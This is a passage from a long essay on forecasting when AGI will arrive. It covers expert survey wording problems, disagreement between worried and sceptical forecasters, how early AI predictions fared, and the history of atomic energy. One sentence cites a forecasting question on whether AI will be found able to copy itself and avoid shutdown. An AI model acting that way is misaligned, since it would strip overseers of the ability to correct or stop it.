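| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
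| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Grace and colleagues published the 2023 results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The newest results are from 2024, and the researchers who collected them don't know why the gap is so large, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Perhaps people who think about occupations picture the hardest job to automate, while people who think about tasks picture a typical one.

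Neither date better represents what AI researchers think. But AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* found that people have reported the task dates far more widely than the occupation dates. It combines the two into a single estimate, partly because separate results let readers pick whichever they prefer. Readers who know only one of the figures will think researchers expect complete automation around 2042 or around 2098, depending on which one they saw.

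The dates have moved earlier whichever question one prefers. The task date was 2061 in the 2016 survey, had hardly changed by the 2022 survey, and then moved 12 years earlier in the 2023 survey.

AI Impacts collected the newest figures in December 2024 but didn't publish them until September 2026, so respondents answered long before the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic. The survey went to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published in six leading venues in 2023, and about 10% replied. It probably reached too few people at the leading AI companies, who see the newest systems first, because those companies now publish less in those venues.

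A Forecasting Research Institute survey also had a wording problem. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that experts gave, on average, a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most resemble a "rapid" progress scenario, the closest of three to what AI company leaders predict. But the question asked what share of the panel would choose that scenario in 2030. One expert might be sure that 2030 will be a borderline case that 23% of the panel will call rapid. Another might see a 23% chance of a leap so obvious that every panellist will call it rapid, and otherwise expects none to. Both expect an average share of 23%, but only the second sees a serious chance of rapid progress.

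The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording, according to a later note to its *Introducing LEAP*. The blogger titotal adds, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, that many panellists probably misread the long, complicated question. If so, some of them may have given the chance of rapid progress after all, and it is unclear exactly what the 23% measures. The institute maintains that its main findings still hold.

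### One curve, several headlines

A forecaster with one well-defined forecast can seem to hold several opinions. A journalist looking at Kokotajlo's probability curve for when AI will match top experts could truthfully report that Kokotajlo considered 2028 the most likely year, that he thought such AI would probably not arrive by 2028, or that he thought it might take more than 25 years.

In his Forethought essay, Ord suggests that much of the dispute over timelines comes from people describing different parts of similar probability distributions. Enthusiasts and people who fear a catastrophe both talk about the next few years, because transformative AI arriving that soon would matter enormously and the chance is not small. More cautious people say that transformative AI is more likely to take 10 to 20 years than a few. Ord's own distribution supports both statements, with about a one-in-five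 chance of transformative AI within five years and a median of 2038.

He also compares three 2023 forecasts of when AI would be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil gave very different medians, but their curves had the same lopsided shape and overlapped a lot.

Murphy and colleagues measured how much of the spread in their panel's forecasts came from this kind of uncertainty. The variance of the panel's pooled probability curve is the average variance within each person's curve plus the variance between people's central estimates. The researchers attributed 49% of the variation to uncertainty within individuals and 51% to disagreement between them. These figures cover questions about topics such as electricity use and test scores, and the split for AGI dates could differ. If it is similar, about half the spread would remain even if all the experts agreed on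 a central date.

### What long argument did not settle

The other half is real disagreement, and in spring 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether discussion could reduce it. It recruited 11 specialists who worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. For eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and by video. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* summarises the full report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024).

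The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation by 2100 fell from 25% to 20% over eight weeks. The sceptics' median rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. Little of this small convergence came from the discussion. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

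Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result. Both groups also thought that by 2100 AI would probably exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The sceptics gave this a 90% chance and the worried group 88%. But when the institute asked what year AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, the worried group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

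Another problem of wording may explain part of that 405-year gap. One reader of the summary asked whether AI would count as having displaced humans if people simply followed the advice of AI systems that served their interests. The institute says it needs more research to explain why the sceptics expected such a long delay after powerful AI. Some of them thought AI would need physical abilities as well as cognitive ones, and that a long tail of tasks would still require people.

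The groups also started from different views of history. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried participants thought about what happened when a more intelligent species arrived, such as when humans wiped out large mammals on most continents. The worried participants also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous abilities demonstrated.

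The institute chose these 22 people because they disagreed strongly, so the study can't show how common such disagreement is. It does suggest that giving informed people more time to argue won't bring their forecasts much closer together.

The expert panel's answers show that people can read the same news differently. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the institute asked panellists to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale where electricity is an 8 and the rise of humans a 10. The experts' average rose only from 7.86 to 8.06 in those nine months. Of the people who answered both times, 15% raised their rating by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point.

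The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon are harder to understand. When the spring survey opened, the best model could complete tasks of 1.5 hours with 80% success. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which implies a doubling about every seven months. The same experts gave a 50% chance of reaching eight hours by 2030. That is only about one and a quarter more doublings, so each doubling after 2026 would take at least two years. Either the experts expected the trend to slow sharply, or they weren't extrapolating it. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model, so most of the progress the experts expected in 2026 had happened by early May.

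### Agreement on AGI, disagreement on what follows

Cotra thinks disagreements about how dangerous AI is and what to do about it are still mostly about timelines, but now about how quickly the world will change after AGI arrives. Many people who aren't very worried have come to expect AGI soon, but they expect it to change the physical world slowly.

Cotra imagines that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. She asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would then make in each calendar year. On the fast-takeoff view, AI first improves itself through software alone, with little visible change in physical technology. Within months it far exceeds human ability, and then it develops technologies that would have taken people centuries. On the slow view, AI's self-improvement also requires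 automated factories and chip production, so the same transformation takes several years. Cotra suspects that most sceptics expect no takeoff at all, and that they think automated science might speed up research modestly or might only keep it from slowing down.

A survey described by Klement in *How fast is AI going to develop?* shows a similar split. Ezra Karger and colleagues asked economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and members of the public about economic growth under different scenarios. Even in the scenario where AI progresses rapidly towards something like AGI by 2030, only the AI industry specialists expected growth of more than 4% a year. An economist who expects 3% growth after AGI and a researcher who expects centuries' worth of technological progress within months could give the same date for AGI and still disagree about almost everything that follows.

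Researchers who define AGI differently can seem to disagree even when they expect exactly the same events. Someone who applies the term to an early, limited system will expect a longer gap between AGI and superintelligence, and so will seem to believe in a slow takeoff. Someone who applies it to a later system will seem to have longer timelines and to expect a faster takeoff.

### Whether disagreement should widen a forecast

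Ord thinks that lasting disagreement is evidence about the date. A person with a narrow range has to believe that well-informed people whose estimates fall outside it are very unlikely to be seeing things more clearly. Ord says that between equals, the other person sees more clearly about half the time. The experts also come from different fields, with evidence and rules of thumb that no single person can fully judge. He concludes that everyone should have a broad distribution, and he points out that many of the experts already do. Epoch AI collected leading estimates in 2023, and every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide.

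80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five groups of forecasters and concludes that all of them have shortened their estimates and that none seems especially reliable.

Pooling forecasts of different events creates uncertainty that no forecaster has. If everybody agreed that AI would automate coding in 2028 and all remote work in 2045, carelessly pooling these as "AGI" dates would still produce a 17-year spread. Ord specifies which event each forecast refers to, but people who follow his advice using published medians may not.

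A more serious objection is that the experts aren't equally reliable. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts did better, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. This suggests giving more weight to people inside the companies, who also see evidence that others can't. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions, covering several kinds of risk, that had resolved by mid-2025.

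The people who expect AGI soonest may also not have reached their views independently. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the researchers who fear extreme risks as a small world, and notes that two of its most influential members, Cotra and Christiano, are married to each other. If such people persuade one another, agreement among ten of them is weaker evidence than agreement among ten strangers.

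New evidence should also change how much weight each camp gets. In 2025, Murphy and colleagues asked experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. People had solved only one of these seven famous mathematical problems. A quarter of the experts gave a chance above 81%, and another quarter gave one below 30%. The optimists therefore thought such a result at least 2.7 times as likely as the doubters did (81 divided by 30). Someone who trusts the two groups equally and then learns that AI has done this should give the optimists about 73% of the weight.

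As a hypothetical example, if the optimists also gave AGI a 60% chance by 2030 and the doubters gave it 10%, the weighted average would rise from 35% to about 47%. That is a large change, but more than half the probability would still fall after 2030. Evidence can make the median date much earlier without removing the long tail of later dates, unless the people who expect late dates had said that such evidence was nearly impossible.

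Ord's argument therefore supports a wide range of dates better than it supports his own median. He settled on a one-in-five chance within five years before METR published its report on Anthropic. In November, Lifland and colleagues forecast a 35–65% chance before 2028. Someone who gives that forecast only a third of the weight gets a 12–22% chance in little more than a year, before counting anyone else's forecast. Keeping the five-year figure at 20% would require a specific reason to distrust Lifland and colleagues, such as their reliance on one company's data.

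### What would tell the camps apart

Benchmark scores probably won't settle the disagreement. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found no significant difference in accuracy between people who expected human-level AI by 2030 and people who expected it later. Erdil and Lifland could forecast the same scores and still disagree about the date, because Erdil thinks benchmarks are weaker evidence of progress towards human-level AI than Lifland does.

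It would be more informative to know how much research companies hand over to AI and whether that speeds up their progress. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) concludes that leading companies are close to handing over the execution of AI research, which includes writing code, preparing training data and supplying the reward signal in training. It uses a scale from 0 (AI has no part in the work) to 5 (AI works fully autonomously). Anthropic estimates that more than 90% of its AI research and development work is at level 3, "AI collaborates", or above. By November 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI agent labour for every workday of human labour.

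If Erdil is right about chips, handing the remaining work to AI should add little speed unless the companies also get more computing power for experiments. The AI Futures Project's forecast implies that progress will keep accelerating as AI takes over choosing experiments. A company could test this by giving two teams the same chips, letting AI choose one team's experiments and its best researchers choose the other's, and comparing the results after some months. A clear win for the AI in 2027 would be strong evidence for the short forecast. As for slower progress, thezvi would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher had appeared by the end of 2028 without a deliberate slowdown.

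In Cotra's slow takeoff, AI would visibly speed up work on factories, robots and materials before it had completely automated science, so progress in physical technology offers a test of her view. Those who expect a fast takeoff and the sceptics both predict little physical change at first, so seeing little change in 2027 wouldn't show which of them was right.

No single observation is likely to lead the worriers and sceptics of 2023 to agree. One of the best near-term questions they found was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, reduce a typical gap between the groups from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Both groups also found it highly informative to ask whether their own peers would change their minds.

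Outsiders also need to see the evidence. Mother Jones quotes a sceptic who complained that METR's redacted report was "missing too much". Cotra, who works at METR, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better concrete evidence. If companies or governments deliberately slow AI development, 2027 could pass without a superhuman AI researcher, and neither camp would learn much from it.

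## How earlier forecasts of AI turned out

People have been forecasting AI since the 1950s. Forecasts for 2027 or 2050 can't be checked yet, but many earlier dates have passed. The most famous early forecasts gave dates that were decades too early. Since about 2021, forecasts of AI's performance on particular tests have often given dates that were too late. Each side of the present dispute can therefore point to the other's record of failed forecasts.

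### Simon and Newell's ten years

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, wrote a speech that Simon gave on 14 November 1957 and that was printed as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). They predicted that within ten years a digital computer would be "the world's chess champion", unless the rules barred it, would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem", and would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. By then, they expected, most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of statements about them (quoted in Conversable Economist, *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*, 2020).

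The chess prediction came true in 1997, thirty years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in a six-game match. The predictions about music and psychology are hard to score, because Simon didn't say which critics would judge the music or how much value would count as "considerable".

Simon and Newell did have some evidence. With a colleague, J. C. Shaw, they had written a program that proved mathematical theorems. Other people's programs could design small electric motors, tell a letter O from a letter A, and play checkers fairly well. They admitted that there were very few such examples, but assumed the methods would also work on much larger problems.

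Simon made an even bolder claim soon afterwards, that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Luke Muehlhauser, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, checked the original sources of many early predictions and dates this one to 1960, not 1965 as people often do (Muehlhauser 2016). He also doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. But people would have a comparative advantage in the jobs where they were least far behind, even if machines were better at all of them. Simon's remark therefore qualifies his forecast for employment more than his forecast of what machines would be able to do, and no machine in 1980 came close to doing all the work a person can.

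Some of the other famous quotations are less reliable. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article has obvious errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald". Minsky did write in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. That forecast was also too early, though by much less.

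Between 1962 and 1970, the mathematician I. J. Good pushed his forecast sixteen years later. In 1962 he guessed that machines would take over the most difficult problems of science in 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine far beyond any human intellect in about 1994, give or take ten years.

The optimists, though easy to quote, may not have been typical. In a 1972 survey, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI estimated when computers would reach adult human intelligence. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. Nobody had built such a system by 2022, so the largest group was right. Muehlhauser found that most early AI publications gave no view on how fast the field would move, and he suspects that sceptics had less reason to write one down. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, did record a sceptical view in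 1963, saying that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came.

### Lighthill and the money

By the early 1970s Britain's Science Research Council was worried that AI research wasn't delivering the promised results, according to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025). The council asked James Lighthill, a mathematician from outside the field, for a report. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers, and the council published his report in 1973.

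The *Lighthill Report*, reproduced by Chilton Computing, divides AI into three kinds of work. Lighthill saw clear aims and some respectable progress in advanced automation and in computer models of the nervous system. He was much more critical of the work meant to connect them, chiefly building robots, and found neither good results nor good reasons to continue it. He also identified the problem of combinatorial explosion, which helps explain Simon and Newell's mistake. The number of possibilities a program has to search can grow so quickly with the size of the problem that a faster computer hardly helps. A method that proves small theorems can therefore be useless for large ones.

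The report caused a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics and their funders that lasted almost a decade. According to one history that Muehlhauser quotes, the government ended support for AI research at all but two universities.

Failed predictions were only part of the reason. In *What is science for?*, Agar (2020) used Lighthill's papers to show that the council had steered the supposedly independent report from an early stage. Lighthill had also believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems, so he was unlikely to approve of robots built for general insight.

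Funding in the United States was less steady. In 1966 an official committee found no useful machine translation of general scientific text and no immediate prospect of any, and the government cancelled its funding for translation projects. Yet Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who wrote a history of the field, calls the years from about 1975 to 1985 boom times, because promising applications kept money coming in. That boom was mostly in expert systems, programs that follow rules taken from specialists, so its end is weak evidence about forecasts of human-level AI.

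By then researchers had largely stopped making such forecasts. The collection that Muehlhauser examined has only three by individuals from between 1971 and 1992.

### Dreyfus, chess and Go

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked optimists about AI in a 1965 report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. In a talk on AI predictions, the researcher Stuart Armstrong described Dreyfus as basically claiming that AI had nearly reached the limit of its potential. One of Dreyfus's points was that computers still played chess badly. Two years later, a program called Mac Hack beat him at chess. Dreyfus responded that he had been describing the programs of 1965, not setting a limit for later ones.

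Muehlhauser expected Dreyfus's 1965 report to be poor, but it impressed him. He thinks Dreyfus was largely right about the methods of the 1960s, and for roughly the right reasons. But Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he seems to have meant a computer programmed in the style of the time. Many of those claims were wrong as written. The narrower claims didn't cover methods that nobody had invented yet, so they didn't predict when AI would arrive.

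The same problem affects any forecast that rests on what current systems lack, including Erdil's. The board game Go, for example, has far too many positions for the kind of search that won at chess, and before 2016 many specialists thought programs were about ten years from beating the best players. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. AlphaGo used neural networks to judge positions, so the specialists could have been right that search alone wouldn't be enough and still have been wrong about the date.

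### The 2022 tournament

Remarks about Go are hard to score because few included a probability. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, asked for probabilities. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The institute rewarded both accurate predictions and written reasons that made other people's predictions more accurate. Forecasting closed on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT came out.

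One question was when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that only a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* also gives the chances for three benchmark scores:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
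|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (questions from 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (comprehension of long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

All four results depended on the same advance in language models, so it would be fairer to count them as one large surprise, or perhaps two, than as four independent tests. If they had been independent, the combined result would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'.

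The experts forecast AI more accurately than the superforecasters, but they did worse on green technology, where both groups were too optimistic. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts may simply expect more of technology than superforecasters do, which makes their forecasts more accurate in fast-moving fields and less accurate in slower ones. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and on average individuals in neither group were more accurate than a simple extrapolation of the existing trend.

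The word "expert" was also used loosely. According to the discussion under Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common.

Forecasters made similar errors in other contests. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes those run by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt between 2021 and 2023. Superforecasters underestimated benchmark progress by the widest margin. Machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved by the second year, but superforecasters kept underestimating progress.

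But forecasters haven't always underestimated AI progress. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) mentions an analysis of 64 AI questions resolved by July 2021 on Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts. The analysis found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected too much progress. A table in Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares the dates surveyed researchers predicted for specific milestones with what happened. AI could write simple sorting programs in 2021, five years earlier than predicted, but a robot that folds laundry as well as the best humans had not arrived by the predicted date.

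In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares use the 2.3% figure to argue that nobody can say when dangerous AI will come. They add that Metaculus's forecast date for general AI moved from 2049 to 2033 between 2021 and 2023. But these errors were all in the direction of expecting AI too late, and a forecaster who knew that this would continue could correct for it by choosing earlier dates. Simon erred in the opposite direction, so it is risky to assume that the recent pattern will last.

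### Armstrong and Sotala's collection

Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012) is the largest study of forecasts of human-level AI itself. It covers 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave some date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year. He took the middle of a range, or the year with a 50% chance if the forecaster gave one. For a survey he used the median expert's answer, so a survey of 67 computer scientists could have the same weight as one journalist's prediction.

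Armstrong and Sotala classed 62 predictions as expert, and 21 of these put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead. So did 13 of the 33 other predictions, and a set of 15 predictions that had already failed had a similar spread. They concluded that experts did no better than anyone else. They also found little support for the popular idea that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected life.

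Armstrong and Sotala agree that their comparison of experts with non-experts rests on an error. Katja Grace, in AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, explains that the spreadsheet had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority or on something else, such as a model. As a result, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and several other people appeared in both groups.

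Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by the kind of person who made them:

| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups are small, but they differ a good deal. The tendency to predict that AI is about 20 years away looks strongest among people who had chosen to work on AGI or write about it. That could be because they knew more, or because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to take up the subject.

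The collection has its own biases. In an edited version with 65 forecasts by individuals, Muehlhauser found that about 70% came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. The people who assembled the collection had links to those futurists and might have found quite different forecasts if they had known more machine-learning researchers.

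A more basic problem is that until somebody builds AGI, the only forecasts we can show to be wrong are those that predicted it too early. A forecast of AGI by 1990 failed when 1990 passed without it, but a forecast of more than 75 years can't be shown to be too pessimistic until AGI arrives. This would be true however good or bad forecasters are on average. Many people have said AGI was 20 years away, and most of them were wrong, since the same answer can't be right in both 1970 and 1990. That doesn't tell us whether the people who said it in 2010 were wrong.

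Armstrong and Sotala's more durable argument is that people become good at judgements when they quickly learn whether they were right, and nobody has had that feedback on predictions of when AGI will arrive. They also argue that people can schedule work fairly well when it needs only effort and money, but not when it needs a new idea, as with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem from the nineteenth century.

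### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* made unusually specific predictions, so they could be checked early. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the pace of real progress with their scenario, with 1 meaning exactly on schedule. The average was about 0.65 across categories of prediction and 0.75 across the 15 individual predictions, which had a median of 0.84. However, seven of the 15 were about computing power, which they thought was a weaker guide to timelines than AI's abilities.

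The AI Futures Project predicted that AI would score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, but progress was slower. The scenario also gave the leading company a lead of three to nine months, while Lifland and Kokotajlo judged the real lead to be two months at most. Most of the descriptive predictions held up. AI agents for everyday errands appeared in 2025 but few people used them, while agents for programmers quickly became popular.

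The scenario came out in April 2025, and its takeoff begins 21 months later, at the start of 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff would begin after 32 months, in December 2027, and end in mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The AI Futures Project graded its own forecasts, though it published the spreadsheet. It may have been too harsh in one respect. In a later reply, it explained that it had overestimated how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025, before a METR trial suggested otherwise. AI's help grew during 2025, but from a lower starting point than the scenario assumed.

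Even a good grade for 2025 would have been weak evidence for the 2027 predictions. The predictions for 2025 mostly continued existing trends in spending, computing power and test scores, and someone who expected AGI in 2045 could have made nearly all of them. The later steps require AI to greatly speed up AI research, which it wasn't yet doing. Consistent with this, Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI early and those who expected it late forecast 2025 about equally well.

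In February 2026, events seemed to be moving at about two-thirds of the pace the scenario predicted. By November, AI was apparently speeding up research at Anthropic by as much as the scenario had predicted for some months later. That estimate depends heavily on METR's judgement, but it deserves more weight than the whole 2025 grade because it concerns one of the steps the camps disagree about.

*Situational awareness a two year scorecard* shows the same gap between early and late steps in the 2024 forecasts of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. It marks as wrong his claim that secret algorithms would give American companies a lasting lead. When the scorecard was written, it was still too early to judge his forecasts of AGI by 2027 and the intelligence explosion that should follow.

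Kokotajlo's reputation rests partly on a forecast he published in 2021, written as a history of the years up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten judged in 2025 that it read like a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable account of what had happened. That is impressive, especially since few people tried anything so detailed. But readers noticed the forecast because it turned out largely right, and nobody keeps a list of similar posts that turned out wrong.

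Detailed models can also be right about most things and still miss the date. Cotra's 2020 model of AI timelines came close on how much companies would spend and how cheap computing would become, but it assumed that better algorithms would make training only about 30% more efficient each year. A later review by Scott Alexander, which a commenter quotes under the grading post, puts the real figure at 200%. Over five years, the assumed rate multiplies efficiency by 3.7 and Alexander's by 243.

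### When the test falls and little else changes

Many AI researchers in the 1950s and 1960s believed that a machine that played great chess would have reached the core of human intelligence. That belief probably made Simon's other predictions seem more reasonable to him. When Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, it could do almost nothing except play chess, so the win meant much less than people had expected forty years earlier.

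The Olympiad result may be weak evidence for the same reason, though less so, since the language models that can do such mathematics can do much else too. A forecaster who gave that result a 2.3% chance in 2022 might have been picturing a system that would also have transformed mathematics or the economy by the time it won. Economic effects have come more slowly than gains in test scores. Aschenbrenner's scorecard shows AI revenue well short of his forecast of roughly $100 billion a year, even though it rates AI agents as strong at coding. So the superforecasters' error on test scores doesn't show that they are equally wrong about growth or employment.

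Forecasts of those wider effects are harder to score. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* examined old forecasts made ten or more years ahead but could conclude little from them, because most were too vague to judge and few came with a probability. They could also rarely be compared with a simple rule, such as assuming no change.

The 2022 tournament avoided most of these faults, but its next questions don't resolve until 2030. They cover the share of people in rich countries who are working or looking for work, the share of American output that comes from software, and whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that last one a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%. On the questions resolved so far, participants' accuracy has had almost no correlation with their beliefs about long-term risk.

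## How disputes over the arrival of other technologies turned out

Some technologies arrived while leading experts still doubted them, and others came years late or still haven't arrived. In *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*, the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko agrees with the general impression that technology forecasts are far too optimistic, but says wireless telephony surprised even some of the people who invented and promoted it.

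### Atomic energy before 1939

By 1903 physicists knew that radioactive atoms held enormous amounts of energy. They spent the next 35 years disagreeing about whether anyone could release it at will, as Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986) describe in *Nuclear Fission*. In 1922 the Russian mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky was sure people would control atomic energy, perhaps soon or perhaps after a century. The biochemist J. B. S. Haldane expected it too, but only after people had traveled to the moon. Robert Millikan, who led the California Institute of Technology, thought the creator had made the world foolproof against an atomic disaster.

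The most famous dismissal came from Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, who told a scientific meeting in September 1933 that anyone who looked for power from splitting atoms was talking moonshine. In 1932 two members of his Cambridge laboratory had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electron volts (a unit for the energy of single particles), but only about one proton in 100 million split a nucleus. With protons of one million electron volts, the machine used roughly six million times as much energy as the splits released.

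It isn't clear how strong a forecast Rutherford meant to make. Badash and colleagues quote a version that applies only "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". *Nature* left out that condition, and a biography reports him saying that people would probably never control atomic energy well enough for commercial use. *Advent calendar #23* (2011) describes the historian John Jenkin's argument that Rutherford privately foresaw a terrible weapon and played down the possibility to delay it. By 1936 Rutherford was saying publicly that slow neutrons opened up new possibilities, if someone could find a cheap way to produce them.

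Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany that spring, read about the speech in a London newspaper. In *Reminiscences*, Szilard (1968) recalls that he thought of a way round the problem as the traffic light turned green and he crossed Southampton Row. A neutron has no electric charge, so a nucleus doesn't repel it. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two could split two more nuclei, which would release four neutrons, and so on. In a large enough mass, the reaction would keep itself going. Rutherford's arithmetic was right for a machine that had to supply the energy for every hit, but a chain reaction wouldn't need such a machine.

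Szilard didn't know which element could sustain a chain reaction. He suspected beryllium, partly because the published mass of helium was wrong. In 1934 he applied for a patent on the chain reaction. He later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, because he had read a novel by H. G. Wells about a war with atomic bombs. Other physicists showed little interest. Niels Bohr said in 1936 that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, the more remote practical atomic energy seemed.

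In December 1938 Szilard gave up too and asked the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. That month, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that bombarding uranium with neutrons produced barium, a much lighter element. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two, and Frisch named the process fission. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome had been bombarding uranium since 1934 and thought it was probably making new, heavier elements.

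The person who had taken the idea most seriously abandoned it just as the evidence arrived. Badash and colleagues explain that even the optimists had based their hopes on improving known processes, and nobody had predicted a new one. The American National Academies warn that forecasts based only on historical data have the same weakness, leaving people open to surprise from rapid or nonlinear developments. However, the fission case doesn't show when to expect such a surprise, and someone who forecast a breakthrough every year from 1903 would have been wrong 35 times.

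### Fermi, Szilard and the 10%

When news of fission reached New York in January 1939, Szilard wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to keep their results on chain reactions secret, for fear that they would help Germany build a bomb. Fermi, who had just arrived at Columbia University as a refugee from Fascist Italy, replied, "Nuts!" According to *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from If Anyone Builds It, the physicist Isidor Rabi asked Fermi to explain, and Fermi said that a chain reaction was a remote possibility, by which he meant 10%. Rabi replied that 10% wasn't remote if it meant they might die of it.

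In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart quotes Szilard's later account of his disagreement with Fermi. Both men meant to be cautious. For Fermi, caution meant not making too much of the chance of a chain reaction, while for Szilard it meant preparing as if one were certain. Szilard recorded these memories some twenty years later, when he already knew the outcome.

The two men could have agreed on the 10% chance and still disagreed about secrecy. If secrecy were certain to work, a 10% chance would justify it whenever a German bomb would do more than ten times as much harm as secrecy. If secrecy had only a one-in-five chance of working, the bomb would have to do more than fifty times as much harm. Fermi thought open publication was basic to scientific morality, so he considered the harm from secrecy to be high. Bohr doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts.

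Better evidence came in March, when Fermi's and Szilard's groups both found that fission released neutrons, about two for each split. *Leo Szilard*, a history from the US Energy Department's OSTI, quotes Szilard as having little doubt on the night of his group's discovery that "the world was headed for grief". On 15 March German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Fermi still disliked secrecy, but he accepted the majority's view, and the Columbia physicists asked their journal to hold back the papers. Leading British physicists and a laboratory in Washington agreed to cooperate, as did Bohr, despite his doubts.

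The plan failed in Paris. Frédéric Joliot's team had already published the news that fission releases neutrons, and it refused to delay its next paper. Weart found several reasons for the refusal:

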